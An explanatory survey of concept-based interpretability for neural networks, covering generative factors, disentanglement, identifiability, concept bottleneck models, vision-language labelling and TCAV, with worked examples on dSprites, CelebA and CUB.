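# Mapping neural network representations to human concepts, and the role of disentangled generative factors

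## Representations, generative factors and human concepts

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to account for what machine-learning models do. It describes how a neural network works in words people already use, such as "striped" or "left of centre". A network turns its input, such as a photograph, into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them, but nobody decided in advance what most of those numbers should stand for. Concept-based methods tie some of them to named properties. Some methods search a trained network for a property, while others train the network from the start so that certain numbers follow the names. Most methods also assume that a fairly small set of underlying properties, such as an object's position and size, produced each image, and often that any one of these could have been different while the others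 stayed the same. How much a name can be trusted depends a good deal on whether those assumptions hold.

### What a heatmap leaves open

Earlier explanation methods mostly worked with the raw input. For an image classifier, they usually produce a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to the output. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car that a classifier tags as "positive". The map highlights the car, but it doesn't show whether the classifier responded to redness, to cars in general, or to sportiness. These explanations imply different predictions for a red fire engine or a grey sports car. A sharper map would not help, because all three properties are in the same pixels. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people want to know whether a given concept mattered,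 and which of two concepts mattered more.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can tell from a heatmap which concept matters more to a network. They built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions whose captions varied in reliability. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and testing it on pictures without captions showed roughly which it used. Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study covered only two kinds of map and two of the four networks, and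 the researchers were promoting an alternative method. The task was also easier than the sports car example, because a caption and a cab occupy different pixels.

Heatmaps can be hard to interpret even with a concept's name next to them. In a user evaluation of *LLEXICORP* (2025), a system that explains image classifiers through described concepts, participants agreed with the highlighted areas in only 61% of answers and were often unsure whether the heatmap showed where the concept was. When they accepted both the visual pattern and the highlighted area, they judged the concept plausibly present in 93% of answers and the explanation useful in 89%.

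### The world, the network and the person

Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from the space of a network's states, whose axes are pixels and internal values, to the space in which people think, whose axes are concepts. Marconato and colleagues add a third set of variables for the world that both the network and the person represent.

The generative factors, written G, are properties of the world that help cause the observed data. Together they produce the input X, for example an image. The network encodes X into its representation M, a vector of internal values M1, M2 and so on. A person who sees the same X encodes it separately into H, a set of concepts that they recognise and can name. Neither M nor H directly causes the other. If a value in M behaves like a person's concept of "size", the two agree because both depend on the image and, through it, on the factors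 that produced it. Checking this agreement requires changing a property of the world and observing how both M and H respond.

Human concepts (H) and generative factors (G) are different, though much work treats them as the same. Marconato and colleagues give two examples. A colour-blind observer cannot distinguish some wavelengths that are among the causes of an image. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people understand, while "redness", which everybody understands, is not one of those causes. Concepts also vary from person to person. The term "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, point out that nobody has access to the true generative factors outside artificial datasets, so human annotators label the factors as they perceive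 them. These labels record H, even when a method's mathematics treats them as G.

Artificial datasets are useful precisely because G is known there. The standard one is dSprites, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, released as a "unit test" for methods that try to recover generative factors. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. A program draws it from these factors:

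| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Shape | 3 (square, ellipse, heart) |
| Size | 6 |
| Rotation | 40, around a full turn |
| Horizontal position | 32 |
| Vertical position | 32 |

The dataset has a sixth factor, colour, but it is always white. The dataset contains one noise-free image for each combination of factor values, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

Even in this simple world, a person's concepts can differ from the generative factors. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn, so the tilt a person sees in a square repeats four times over one full cycle of the rotation factor. "Left of centre" is also a human concept, and it covers sixteen values of the horizontal position.

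### Causes, interventions and shared information

Most of the theory uses the language of structural causal models. Such a model is a list of assignments, one per variable, and each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes plus some noise of its own. Take a piece of metal, an example from Marconato and colleagues. Its temperature T comes from outside influences, and its colour comes from its temperature:

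T ← N1
colour ← f(T, N2)

The direction of the arrows matters because an assignment, unlike an equation, cannot be reversed. The intervention do(T = 900) replaces the assignment for the temperature T with the constant 900 and leaves all other assignments unchanged. The metal then glows, since its colour still depends on temperature. Painting the metal red is an intervention on colour and does not change the temperature. Someone who only observes a red glow can infer that the metal is hot, but someone who has just painted it red cannot infer this from its colour.

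The gap between seeing and setting also opens up when two variables share a cause, which statisticians call a confounder. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, imagine a robot handling 3D-printed objects, where some shapes come only in some colours because of what the printers can do. Some made-up numbers will help. Suppose two printers each make half of the objects. With the first, 90% of objects are round and 90% are red; with the second, 10% are round and 10% are red; and within each printer's output shape and colour are independent. Overall, half the objects are red. Among the round ones the share is

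P(red | round) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82.

Yet if somebody takes an object at random and files it round, its colour does not change, so P(red | do(round)) is still 0.5.

The same problem exists inside networks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss language models that refuse some requests. The values at one layer may predict refusal very accurately, but prediction alone cannot rule out that an earlier layer encodes some other concept that could drive both those values and the refusal.

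"Intervention" has a second, sometimes confusing use, for which "concept correction" is a safer name. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) intervene on a concept by replacing the network's predicted value with the correct one, without changing anything in the world. They imagine a model that grades arthritis from an X-ray and treats swelling as evidence. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its grade, although making the patient's knee swell would not cause arthritis.

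One more tool measures how much two variables have to do with each other, whatever the reason. The mutual information between A and B is the amount by which learning B reduces one's uncertainty about A:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair yes-or-no question. In dSprites the horizontal position has 32 equally common values, hence 5 bits of uncertainty, and learning that a shape is left of centre removes exactly 1 of them. Learning the vertical position removes none. In the printer example shape and colour share about 0.32 bits. That figure would be the same if roundness somehow caused redness, since mutual information is symmetric and takes no account of which way the causes run.

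### Two meanings of "disentangled"

Researchers apply the word "disentangled" both to factors in the world and to representations in a network, and the two claims are quite different.

Generative factors are disentangled if each can change without changing the others. In the definition of Suter and colleagues, the factors may have common causes C but must not cause one another, so that for any two of them

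p(Gi | do(Gj = g)) = p(Gi),

even where the ordinary conditional probability p(Gi | Gj = g) comes out different. Shape and colour in the printer example pass: forcing the shape leaves the share of red objects at 0.5, while observing the shape moves it to 0.82. They are correlated and disentangled at once. The temperature and colour of the metal fail, because heating it changes its colour. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use a more everyday pair, foot length and body height. Age and sex affect both, so tall people tend to have long feet, but anyone can picture one varying without the other. The factors of dSprites are disentangled and also uncorrelated, a convenience that real data seldom offers.

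A representation is disentangled, relative to some set of disentangled factors, if each of its variables carries information about at most one of them. More exactly, for every variable Mj there must be some factor Gi such that, as long as Gi stays fixed, forcing the other factors to new values leaves Mj unchanged. Suppose a network has two variables for the position of a sprite with horizontal coordinate x and vertical coordinate y. The representation is disentangled if M1 = x and M2 = y, but not if M1 = x + y and M2 = x − y. The second pair still determines the position completely, but neither variable alone represents the horizontal position.

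The forcing in that definition matters when factors are correlated. A common alternative, which Suter and colleagues also describe, requires each variable to have mutual information with one factor and none with the rest. This works on dSprites, but it would reject a perfect representation of the printed objects. Because the printers correlate shape with colour, a variable that copies the shape exactly also carries 0.32 bits about colour. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that, even with every factor labelled, a method trained to push the mutual information between parts of the representation towards zero cannot encode correlated factors properly. The paper argues for conditional independence as the better target. Some conditioning is natural for the printed objects, because shape and colour share no information among the objects from any one printer.

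Existing unsupervised methods tend to encode correlated factors jointly. Träuble and colleagues found this in a study of 4,260 models, in which they introduced correlations into artificial datasets, for instance between rotation and horizontal position in dSprites. If height and foot length are strongly correlated in the training data, one variable for overall size captures nearly all the information about both, so a network gains little by separating them. The researchers could undo much of the mixing after training with a small number of labels. Most popular benchmark datasets have independent factors by design, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how a method will perform on correlated data.

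Disentanglement also does not guarantee that a variable is understandable. M1 could depend only on horizontal position but have the values for the 32 positions in random order, so that it would jump up and down as a sprite moved steadily to the right. Alignment is the stronger requirement that the name of a human concept keep its meaning when someone applies it to a learned variable.

### When the data cannot decide

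Whether a method can find the right variables depends on identifiability. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data, so that enough data would show which setting is true. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain this with a coin. If heads comes up with probability θ, infinitely many flips would reveal θ. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 84% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so no number of flips and no estimation method can distinguish the two settings.

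Hidden factors have a similar problem. Suppose x and y are independent and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Plotted together, they form a round cloud that looks the same however one turns the axes. Up to a rescaling, x + y and x − y therefore explain the data exactly as well as x and y do, so the data give no reason to prefer the disentangled pair. Choosing between the pairs requires something more, such as factors that do not follow a bell curve (enough when the data are a simple linear mixture of the factors) or measurements over time. Even a method with a guarantee will not separate two things that never vary separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of text in which sentiment and topic always change together.

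In practice, statisticians accept identifiability up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling the variables. But these changes can make a variable's name wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model's concepts fit everything perfectly, but the one labelled "unum", Latin for one, means zero, and "nulla" means one. Only a comparison with a person's concepts can show that the labels need swapping.

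### From attributes to alignment

Classifiers that base their predictions on named attributes predate the current wave of deep learning. Koh and colleagues trace them to two 2009 systems, one by Kumar and colleagues for faces and one by Lampert and colleagues for animals. Networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels soon overtook them in accuracy. In a separate line of work, *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, made disentangling the factors of variation a goal for the field. Kim and colleagues brought concepts back to deep networks in a 2018 conference paper on concept activation vectors, which are directions in a trained network's representation space that separate examples of a concept from other examples. In 2020 Koh and colleagues revived the older design as the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named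 concepts and then predicts its answer from them. It came close to ordinary networks in accuracy on knee X-rays and bird photographs. Neither line of work had said what makes a learned concept interpretable. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) proposed alignment with the generative factors that the user understands, and in 2023 they replaced those factors with the person's own concepts, H. The idea has since spread to methods that learn concepts without labels. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) makes alignment with a human-defined representation the condition for calling such a model interpretable. Labels have also become less of an obstacle, since models trained jointly on images and text can, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), replace the example-by-example annotation that held back the early attribute systems.

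## Choosing the concepts and obtaining labels for them

Before training, a practitioner must decide which concepts to use, what values each can take, and who will label the images. Someone who downloads a dataset with attributes adopts its creators' decisions, and can easily forget that each one is also an assumption about the data. A network can train smoothly and predict well even when some of these assumptions are false.

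### How concepts relate to generative factors

The simplest option is to let each concept be one generative factor, such as "size" or "horizontal position" in dSprites, an artificial dataset of white shapes. This assumes that the factor varies in the data, that it can vary while the others stay fixed, and that a person can see its value. Even dSprites doesn't fully meet these assumptions. Its colour is always white, so labels can't teach a network to distinguish white from other colours, and some rotations of the square look identical. The assumptions are harder to meet with photographs of people. CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, includes both "bald" and "bangs", which can't vary independently because a person with bangs isn't bald.

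A concept can also combine several factors. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*, consider the task of finding images with a heart left of centre. The useful concept for this task depends only on shape and horizontal position. If the task changes to finding hearts in the top half, the factors stay the same, but the useful concept depends on shape and vertical position. Choosing concepts this way assumes that the task is known in advance and that a combination can be distinguished from its parts in the data. If every heart in the training images were on the left, "heart" and "heart left of centre" would have identical labels, and a network could learn either.

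Concepts that combine several factors can be correlated even when the factors are not. In dSprites, one sixth of all images show a heart in the top half, but among images with a heart left of centre, half do, because these images already contain a heart. Changing the heart to a square makes both "heart in the top half" and "heart left of centre" false. A method that pushes its concept variables to be independent would therefore distort these two concepts. This is one reason some methods learn separate variables for the factors and build concepts from them.

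Other concepts, such as the "redness" of a ripe apple, match no factor. The CelebA label "attractive" is a more awkward example, because it describes the annotator's taste at least as much as the face. Anyone who uses such concepts assumes that the input shows whatever people respond to, and that annotators perceive it in the same way as readers of the explanations. The second assumption can fail for redness if an annotator is colour-blind, or for attractiveness if annotators have different tastes.

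As Kazhdan and colleagues argue, nearly all human labels belong in this category, because annotators write down what they perceive. That includes the small labelled sets that some methods for learning disentangled representations rely on, so a variable trained on them represents a concept even if its designers call it a factor. Someone labelling the squares in dSprites by eye, for example, would write down the same tilt for rotations a quarter turn apart, so a network that reproduced their labels perfectly would still not have recovered the rotation factor. This matters much less for some factors, such as horizontal position, which the same person could label almost exactly with a ruler.

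Concepts can also cause one another, as the temperature of a piece of metal causes its glow. Marconato and colleagues point out that people know this and would not call a variable "temperature" if it lacked a similar connection to colour. Heating the metal should change the network's values for both temperature and colour, while painting it should change only the value for colour. Researchers who use such concepts need to know which one causes the other, and need data in which the effect sometimes appears without its usual cause. Photographs from a forge would not be enough, because a network could infer temperature from colour and be right about all of them, but wrong about a railing painted red. Images also can't reveal some differences in temperature, since iron looks the same at 20 degrees and at 150. No factor in dSprites causes another, so good results on it don't show whether a method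 works for causally related concepts.

### Whether the concepts are enough for the task

A concept bottleneck model predicts its answer from the concepts alone, so they must contain everything the image reveals about the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) gives the formal version of this assumption. With image x, concepts c and answer y,

p(y | x, c) = p(y | c),

so for anyone who already knows the concepts, seeing the image as well does not improve the prediction.

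In the heart task, the concept "heart" alone is not enough to determine the answer. One sixth of the images have a heart left of centre, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Knowing whether the shape is a heart reduces this to 0.33 bits, and also knowing whether it is left of centre reduces it to zero. Judging by accuracy would make "heart" seem worthless even though it removes half of the uncertainty, because the best guess from "heart" alone is right in five cases out of six, and so is always answering "no".

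According to Kazhdan and colleagues, when the concepts are insufficient, either the model predicts poorly or its concept variables pick up information that does not belong to the concepts, which is a cause of concept leakage. Concepts that are too close to the task label are also a problem. In the medical dataset Derma, the concepts are seven types of skin lesion, and the task is to predict whether a lesion is malignant. These concepts are nearly the diagnosis itself, so a doctor who doubted the prediction would learn little from an explanation that named the lesion type.

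A concept also has to be learnable from the data. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, warn that concepts chosen in advance can lack predictive power or be hard to learn from the data. Many recent systems ask a language model which features distinguish the classes, and the resulting lists have both problems. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, collected some of the concepts that three such systems used for photographs of birds. They include "loud, rasping voice", which may help to identify a bird but can't be seen in a photograph, and "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", which don't help to identify birds.

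High accuracy is no proof that a concept set is any good. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and separately with words from an article on Roman law. Their model still recognised more than 85% of images from 100 everyday classes. The reason is simple algebra. If f(x) is the list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from the image, one matrix W₁ turns it into concept scores and a second matrix W₂ turns those into class scores, then

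W₂W₁f(x) = Wf(x), where W = W₂W₁.

With enough concepts, W can be whatever matrix classifies best, regardless of the concepts' names. When the researchers added a nonlinear step to the concept stage, using meaningless concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a test to run before any training. A model trained on both images and text scores how well each concept fits an image. The scores of the 100 best-fitting concepts are converted into shares pᵢ that add up to one, and the test computes their entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. On the 100 everyday classes, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law concepts, roughly as if 39 and 90 of the 100 concepts were equally active. The gap was much smaller for birds, at 4.31 for human-annotated attributes and 4.49 for Roman law concepts. The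 test can detect an absurd list of concepts, but it can't show that a list is sufficient, because a few concepts may stand out even when the list omits something the task depends on.

One option is to add concepts until accuracy stops rising. Published systems have used anywhere from 112 to more than 2,000 concepts to classify the birds. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead describes a method that starts with a small set and in each round adds the candidate that best accounts for the current mistakes. Across six image and two text datasets, this method produced smaller sets than earlier annotation-free methods, with accuracy close to that of an unrestricted model.

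### Yes or no, one of several, or a number

Whether a set of concepts is sufficient also depends on the values each concept can take. Reducing horizontal position in dSprites to the yes-or-no concept "left of centre" keeps 1 of its 5 bits of information. That is enough for the heart task, but it doesn't help with a task about whether shapes touch the edge.

Yes-or-no concepts are the usual choice because they are easy to ask about, but they work badly when values exclude one another. Shapes3d, a dataset of computer-drawn 3D scenes, has ten colours each for the floor, wall and object, plus eight sizes and four shapes. Debole and colleagues treat these as 42 separate yes-or-no concepts, so a model can label an object both red and blue. A single categorical concept, "object colour", rules this out and makes evidence for red count against blue.

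Categorical labels ignore the order of values. The eight sizes in Shapes3d run from "miniscule" to "enormous", and mistaking "very big" for "enormous" should count as a smaller error than mistaking it for "miniscule". Numerical labels keep the order but assume that one exists. This assumption fails for rotation, because a shape turned by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one turned by 1 degree, even though the numbers are far apart. Representing the angle by the two coordinates of a point on a circle avoids this problem. Marconato and colleagues allow for such cases by letting a group of variables represent a group of concepts, as long as a person can understand how they are related. For example, horizontal and vertical position can share a group, but nose shape and sky colour should not.

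### Expert labels and class-level labels

Expert labels come closest to recording the intended concept, but they are expensive. In experiments by Kazhdan and colleagues on dSprites and Shapes3d, concept bottleneck models and a weakly supervised disentanglement method both needed labels for close to 40% of the training images before average concept accuracy passed 60%. Crowd workers are cheaper, but Marconato and colleagues note that they cannot replace a specialist in a field such as medical diagnosis. Annotations from several sources may also mix different meanings of a word. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on generic labels first, then adjusting the model with a few labels from the person who will use it.

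Class-level labels save effort because annotators describe each class only once. The best-known example is CUB, a collection of bird photographs from 200 species. Crowd workers had described the individual birds, but their answers were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wing". They kept 112 attributes, and later studies generally use this version. Labeling the species from scratch would take 200 × 112 = 22,400 answers, while labeling each of the 4,800 training images would take 537,600.

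The vote removes careless mistakes, but it also removes real differences between birds of the same species. A young bird is labelled with adult plumage, and a bird whose belly is hidden behind a branch still gets a belly label. The vote also makes the attributes correlated, because 200 species allow at most 200 combinations. A network can score well on "black wing" by recognising the species from its beak, so training on class-level labels can teach it to use the wrong evidence. Unless two species have identical attributes, the concepts determine the species by construction, which makes the set look more sufficient than it would with attributes recorded bird by bird.

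### Labels from vision-language models

Models trained on both images and text can label images without annotators. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the main methods. CLIP, a widely used model of this type, converts an image and a phrase into two vectors, and the similarity between them is the concept score. A detector such as Grounding DINO draws a box around any object that matches the phrase. A model that answers questions, such as LLaVA, can be asked whether the image contains the concept.

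Debole and colleagues compared such labels with the existing human or ground-truth annotations on three datasets. The task was to detect a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3d, to predict the recorded gender from the other 39 attributes in CelebA, and to identify the species from the 112 attributes in CUB. The table gives precision, the share of positive labels that were correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the labeller found, both averaged over concepts.

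| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The Shapes3d results are very poor. Five of the 42 concepts apply to each image, so random answers would be correct about 12% of the time, and LLaVA's precision was 13%. The researchers suspect that the artificial scenes were too unlike the models' training images. All three labellers date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers used a small version of LLaVA to save computation, so the figures are a poor guide to current frontier models. The good results on birds are also somewhat suspect. The prompt for LLaVA began with the name of the class, so the model could have based its answers partly on information about the species from its training. If the reference labels are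 the same for every bird of a species, such answers would count as correct whatever the photograph showed.

The researchers then trained concept bottleneck models on the different labels. They scored predictions of the final answer with F1, which combines precision and recall, and predictions of the concepts with AUC, which measures how well the scores rank images that have a concept above those that don't. Disentanglement is high if each learned concept predicts only one annotated concept. Leakage is high if the learned concepts predict the answer better than the annotated ones do. These are the results for CelebA, in order of concept AUC:

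| Model | Source of labels | Answer F1 | Concept AUC | Disentanglement | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Naïve | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

All five models predicted the answer well, and the three with the worst concepts did slightly better than the one trained on human labels. Good predictions were no sign of good concepts on other datasets either. On Shapes3d, LF-CBM reached an F1 of 0.96 with a concept AUC of 0.31, while the standard model scored 0.99 on both measures. On CUB, LF-CBM identified species better than VLG-CBM did (0.68 against 0.60), despite a much lower concept AUC (0.25 against 0.79).

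Debole and colleagues also conclude that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. Their results support this for leakage. Of the four machine-labelled models, the LLaVA-trained one had the most accurate concepts but also the most leakage, while LaBo leaked about as much as the model trained on human labels. The conclusion looks too strong for disentanglement, because disentanglement scores put the five models in the same order as concept AUC on all three datasets, apart from ties.

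The study describes its AUC values as areas under the standard ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, but many are far lower, which is odd. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, reports 0.66 for LaBo and 0.68 for LF-CBM on CelebA. The order of the models is the same there, so the order is safer to rely on than the values.

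### Adding a few human labels

The follow-up looks for a compromise between the two sources. It keeps the vectors that a pretrained model computes from images and replaces the model's concept labels with a few from people. Similar images tend to have nearby vectors, so a labelled image is informative about its neighbours. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a quantity from nearby examples, spreads the labels. For images with vectors a and b, the strength of the connection is

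K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²),

where α sets the overall scale and ρ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. The process also gives an uncertainty for each estimate, so the annotator can spend time on the concepts where a label would help most.

Debole and colleagues started with 40 annotated images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. With CLIP's vectors, this gave a higher concept F1 than any of the three earlier systems with machine-made labels:

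| Dataset | Share of training images labelled | Best machine-labelled system | With 340 labelled images | Standard bottleneck, all images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The gain on birds was small because Grounding DINO's labels were already good there. The researchers also tried vectors from DINOv3, a model trained on images without any text, and these did even better on CUB, at 0.89. The vectors evidently helped by capturing which images are alike, which a model can learn without language. With DINOv3's vectors, a plain linear classifier trained on the same few labels did about as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma, so the Gaussian process is not always necessary.

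The expense of human labels is therefore a weaker objection than it was when Kazhdan and colleagues labelled 40% of a dataset. On CelebA, however, disentanglement with a few hundred labels reached at most 0.43, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on all the labels.

### What to write down before training

The right-hand column fills in this checklist for CUB with its 112 class-level attributes.

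| Assumption to record | Bird photographs |
|---|---|
| What the concepts refer to | Colours, patterns and shapes as crowd workers saw them |
| Whose understanding the names should match | A reader who knows words such as "nape" |
| Which concepts vary separately in the data | Only those that differ between species, in at most 200 combinations |
| Which concepts cause others | None; the species is a common cause of them all |
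| What the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts | Nothing, if no two species share all 112 attributes |
| Which values exclude one another | None; "brown wing" and "grey wing" are separate questions |
| Whether the input always shows the concept | No; the labels include parts that are out of sight |
| Who or what supplied the labels | Crowd workers for each image, then a majority vote within each species |

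## Reading concepts out of a trained network

Designers often train a network to give good answers without any particular concepts in mind. Someone with examples of a concept can still look for it in the trained network's internal values, without changing the network. Some methods examine one concept at a time, while others try to account for all of the network's answers with a set of concepts.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

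Kim and colleagues define a concept by examples. To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects photos of striped things and random photos. The photos can come from anywhere, and in one test 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the values at one layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the striped photos from the random ones. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the striped side.

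Suppose the layer has only two values, a₁ and a₂, and the classifier's boundary is 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 10. The vector (3, 4) is perpendicular to this boundary. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

The next step is to see how the network's score for "zebra" responds to a small push in this direction. If h is the part of the network that turns the layer's values a into the zebra score, the response is the directional derivative

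S = ∇h(a) · v.

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each value. It usually differs from image to image, because the rest of the network is not linear. Here are some invented gradients for five photos of zebras:

| Photo | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 4 | (3, −2) | 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 |
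| 5 | (−2, −1) | −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0 |

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of photos with a positive S, here 4/5 = 0.8. The score ignores the size of S, so a high score doesn't mean that the concept has a large effect. In this example, the average of S is −0.2 because the fifth photo's negative value outweighs the other four. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes size into account.

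A linear classifier will find some direction even if the "concept" is a random set of photos. The usual safeguard is to repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photos each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. A meaningless direction should average 0.5, because reversing a vector flips every sign and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. The test removed some results in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras. But with so many repetitions, it can also pass very weak effects. An average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

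In two widely used image classifiers, the method found some expected links, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras, and some unwelcome ones, such as a strong link between "female" and aprons. Better evidence comes from the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, where Kim and colleagues knew roughly what each network relied on. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks, and the TCAV scores reflected this. For cucumbers, the score for the picture and the accuracy on pictures without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable. The test covered only four networks and two very different concepts.

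The researchers also tried a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild disease, grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight when grading mild disease.

### When the direction is not the concept

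A concept activation vector represents the concept it is named for only if the layer encodes that concept, the concept corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space, and the concept is not confounded with something else in the examples used to compute the vector.

The first condition is the easiest to check, by testing the linear classifier on photos that were not used to train it. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for objects improved towards the output. A poor result at one layer therefore does not prove that the network lacks the concept. The layer may also encode the concept in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. For example, no single direction can represent the angle of a shape through a full rotation.

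Researchers still dispute how well directions describe concepts in networks generally. Many have thought that networks represent more concepts in a layer than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that ordinary design problems explain much of the classic evidence for this view, and that most neurons in newer networks are understandable on their own. If so, many concepts would lie along the simplest directions, those of single neurons.

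The examples are often the weakest point. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, evidently because the vector reflected the suits in the training pictures. In the zebra example, suppose that a₁ follows stripes and a₂ follows grass, and that most of the striped photos showed grass while few of the random ones did. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then points more towards grass than stripes. The pure stripe direction, (1, 0), gives a TCAV score of 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the pure grass direction, (0, 1), gives 0.2. Repeating the test with new random photos won't reveal the mistake, since grass is as rare in them. Photos of unstriped objects on grass would be better counterexamples. Kim and colleagues do something similar for related textures, using dotted and meshed pictures as counterexamples to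 striped ones.

### Decodable or used

Even a perfect classifier shows only that the concept can be decoded from the layer. The network may not use the concept. Testing whether it does requires changing the layer's values and seeing whether the output changes.

Take a striped photo with the values a = (4, 2), and assume v really is the stripe direction. The amount of a along v is a · v = 4. Subtracting that part erases the concept reading:

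a − (a · v)v = (4, 2) − (2.4, 3.2) = (1.6, −1.2).

If the rest of the network computes its zebra score as a₁ + a₂, removing the stripe direction lowers the score from 6 to 0.4, so the network was using that direction. If it computes the score as 4a₁ − 3a₂, the score stays at 10, so this second network's answer did not depend on the stripes, even though they were just as decodable.

Instead of erasing the amount along v, one can replace it with the amount from a photo of something plain, which keeps the values closer to those that normally occur in the network, or push the values along v by a chosen distance. The TCAV score is based on an infinitely small push, so unlike the classifier's accuracy, it gives some evidence of whether the network uses the concept. It can still miss a concept when the output has levelled off. If a photo already has so many stripes that a few more make no difference,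 S is zero even though erasing them all would change the answer.

These tests can mislead whether or not the output changes. Erasing stripes from one place may have no effect if the network also stores them elsewhere. Training a new classifier on the edited values is a way to check whether the stripes are gone. If the output does change, the cause may be grass that appeared with the stripes in the examples, or edited values so unusual that the network behaves erratically. Pushing the values equally far in random directions helps rule out erratic behavior. Ruling out grass requires better examples, such as stripes without grass.

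### Extracting a readable copy

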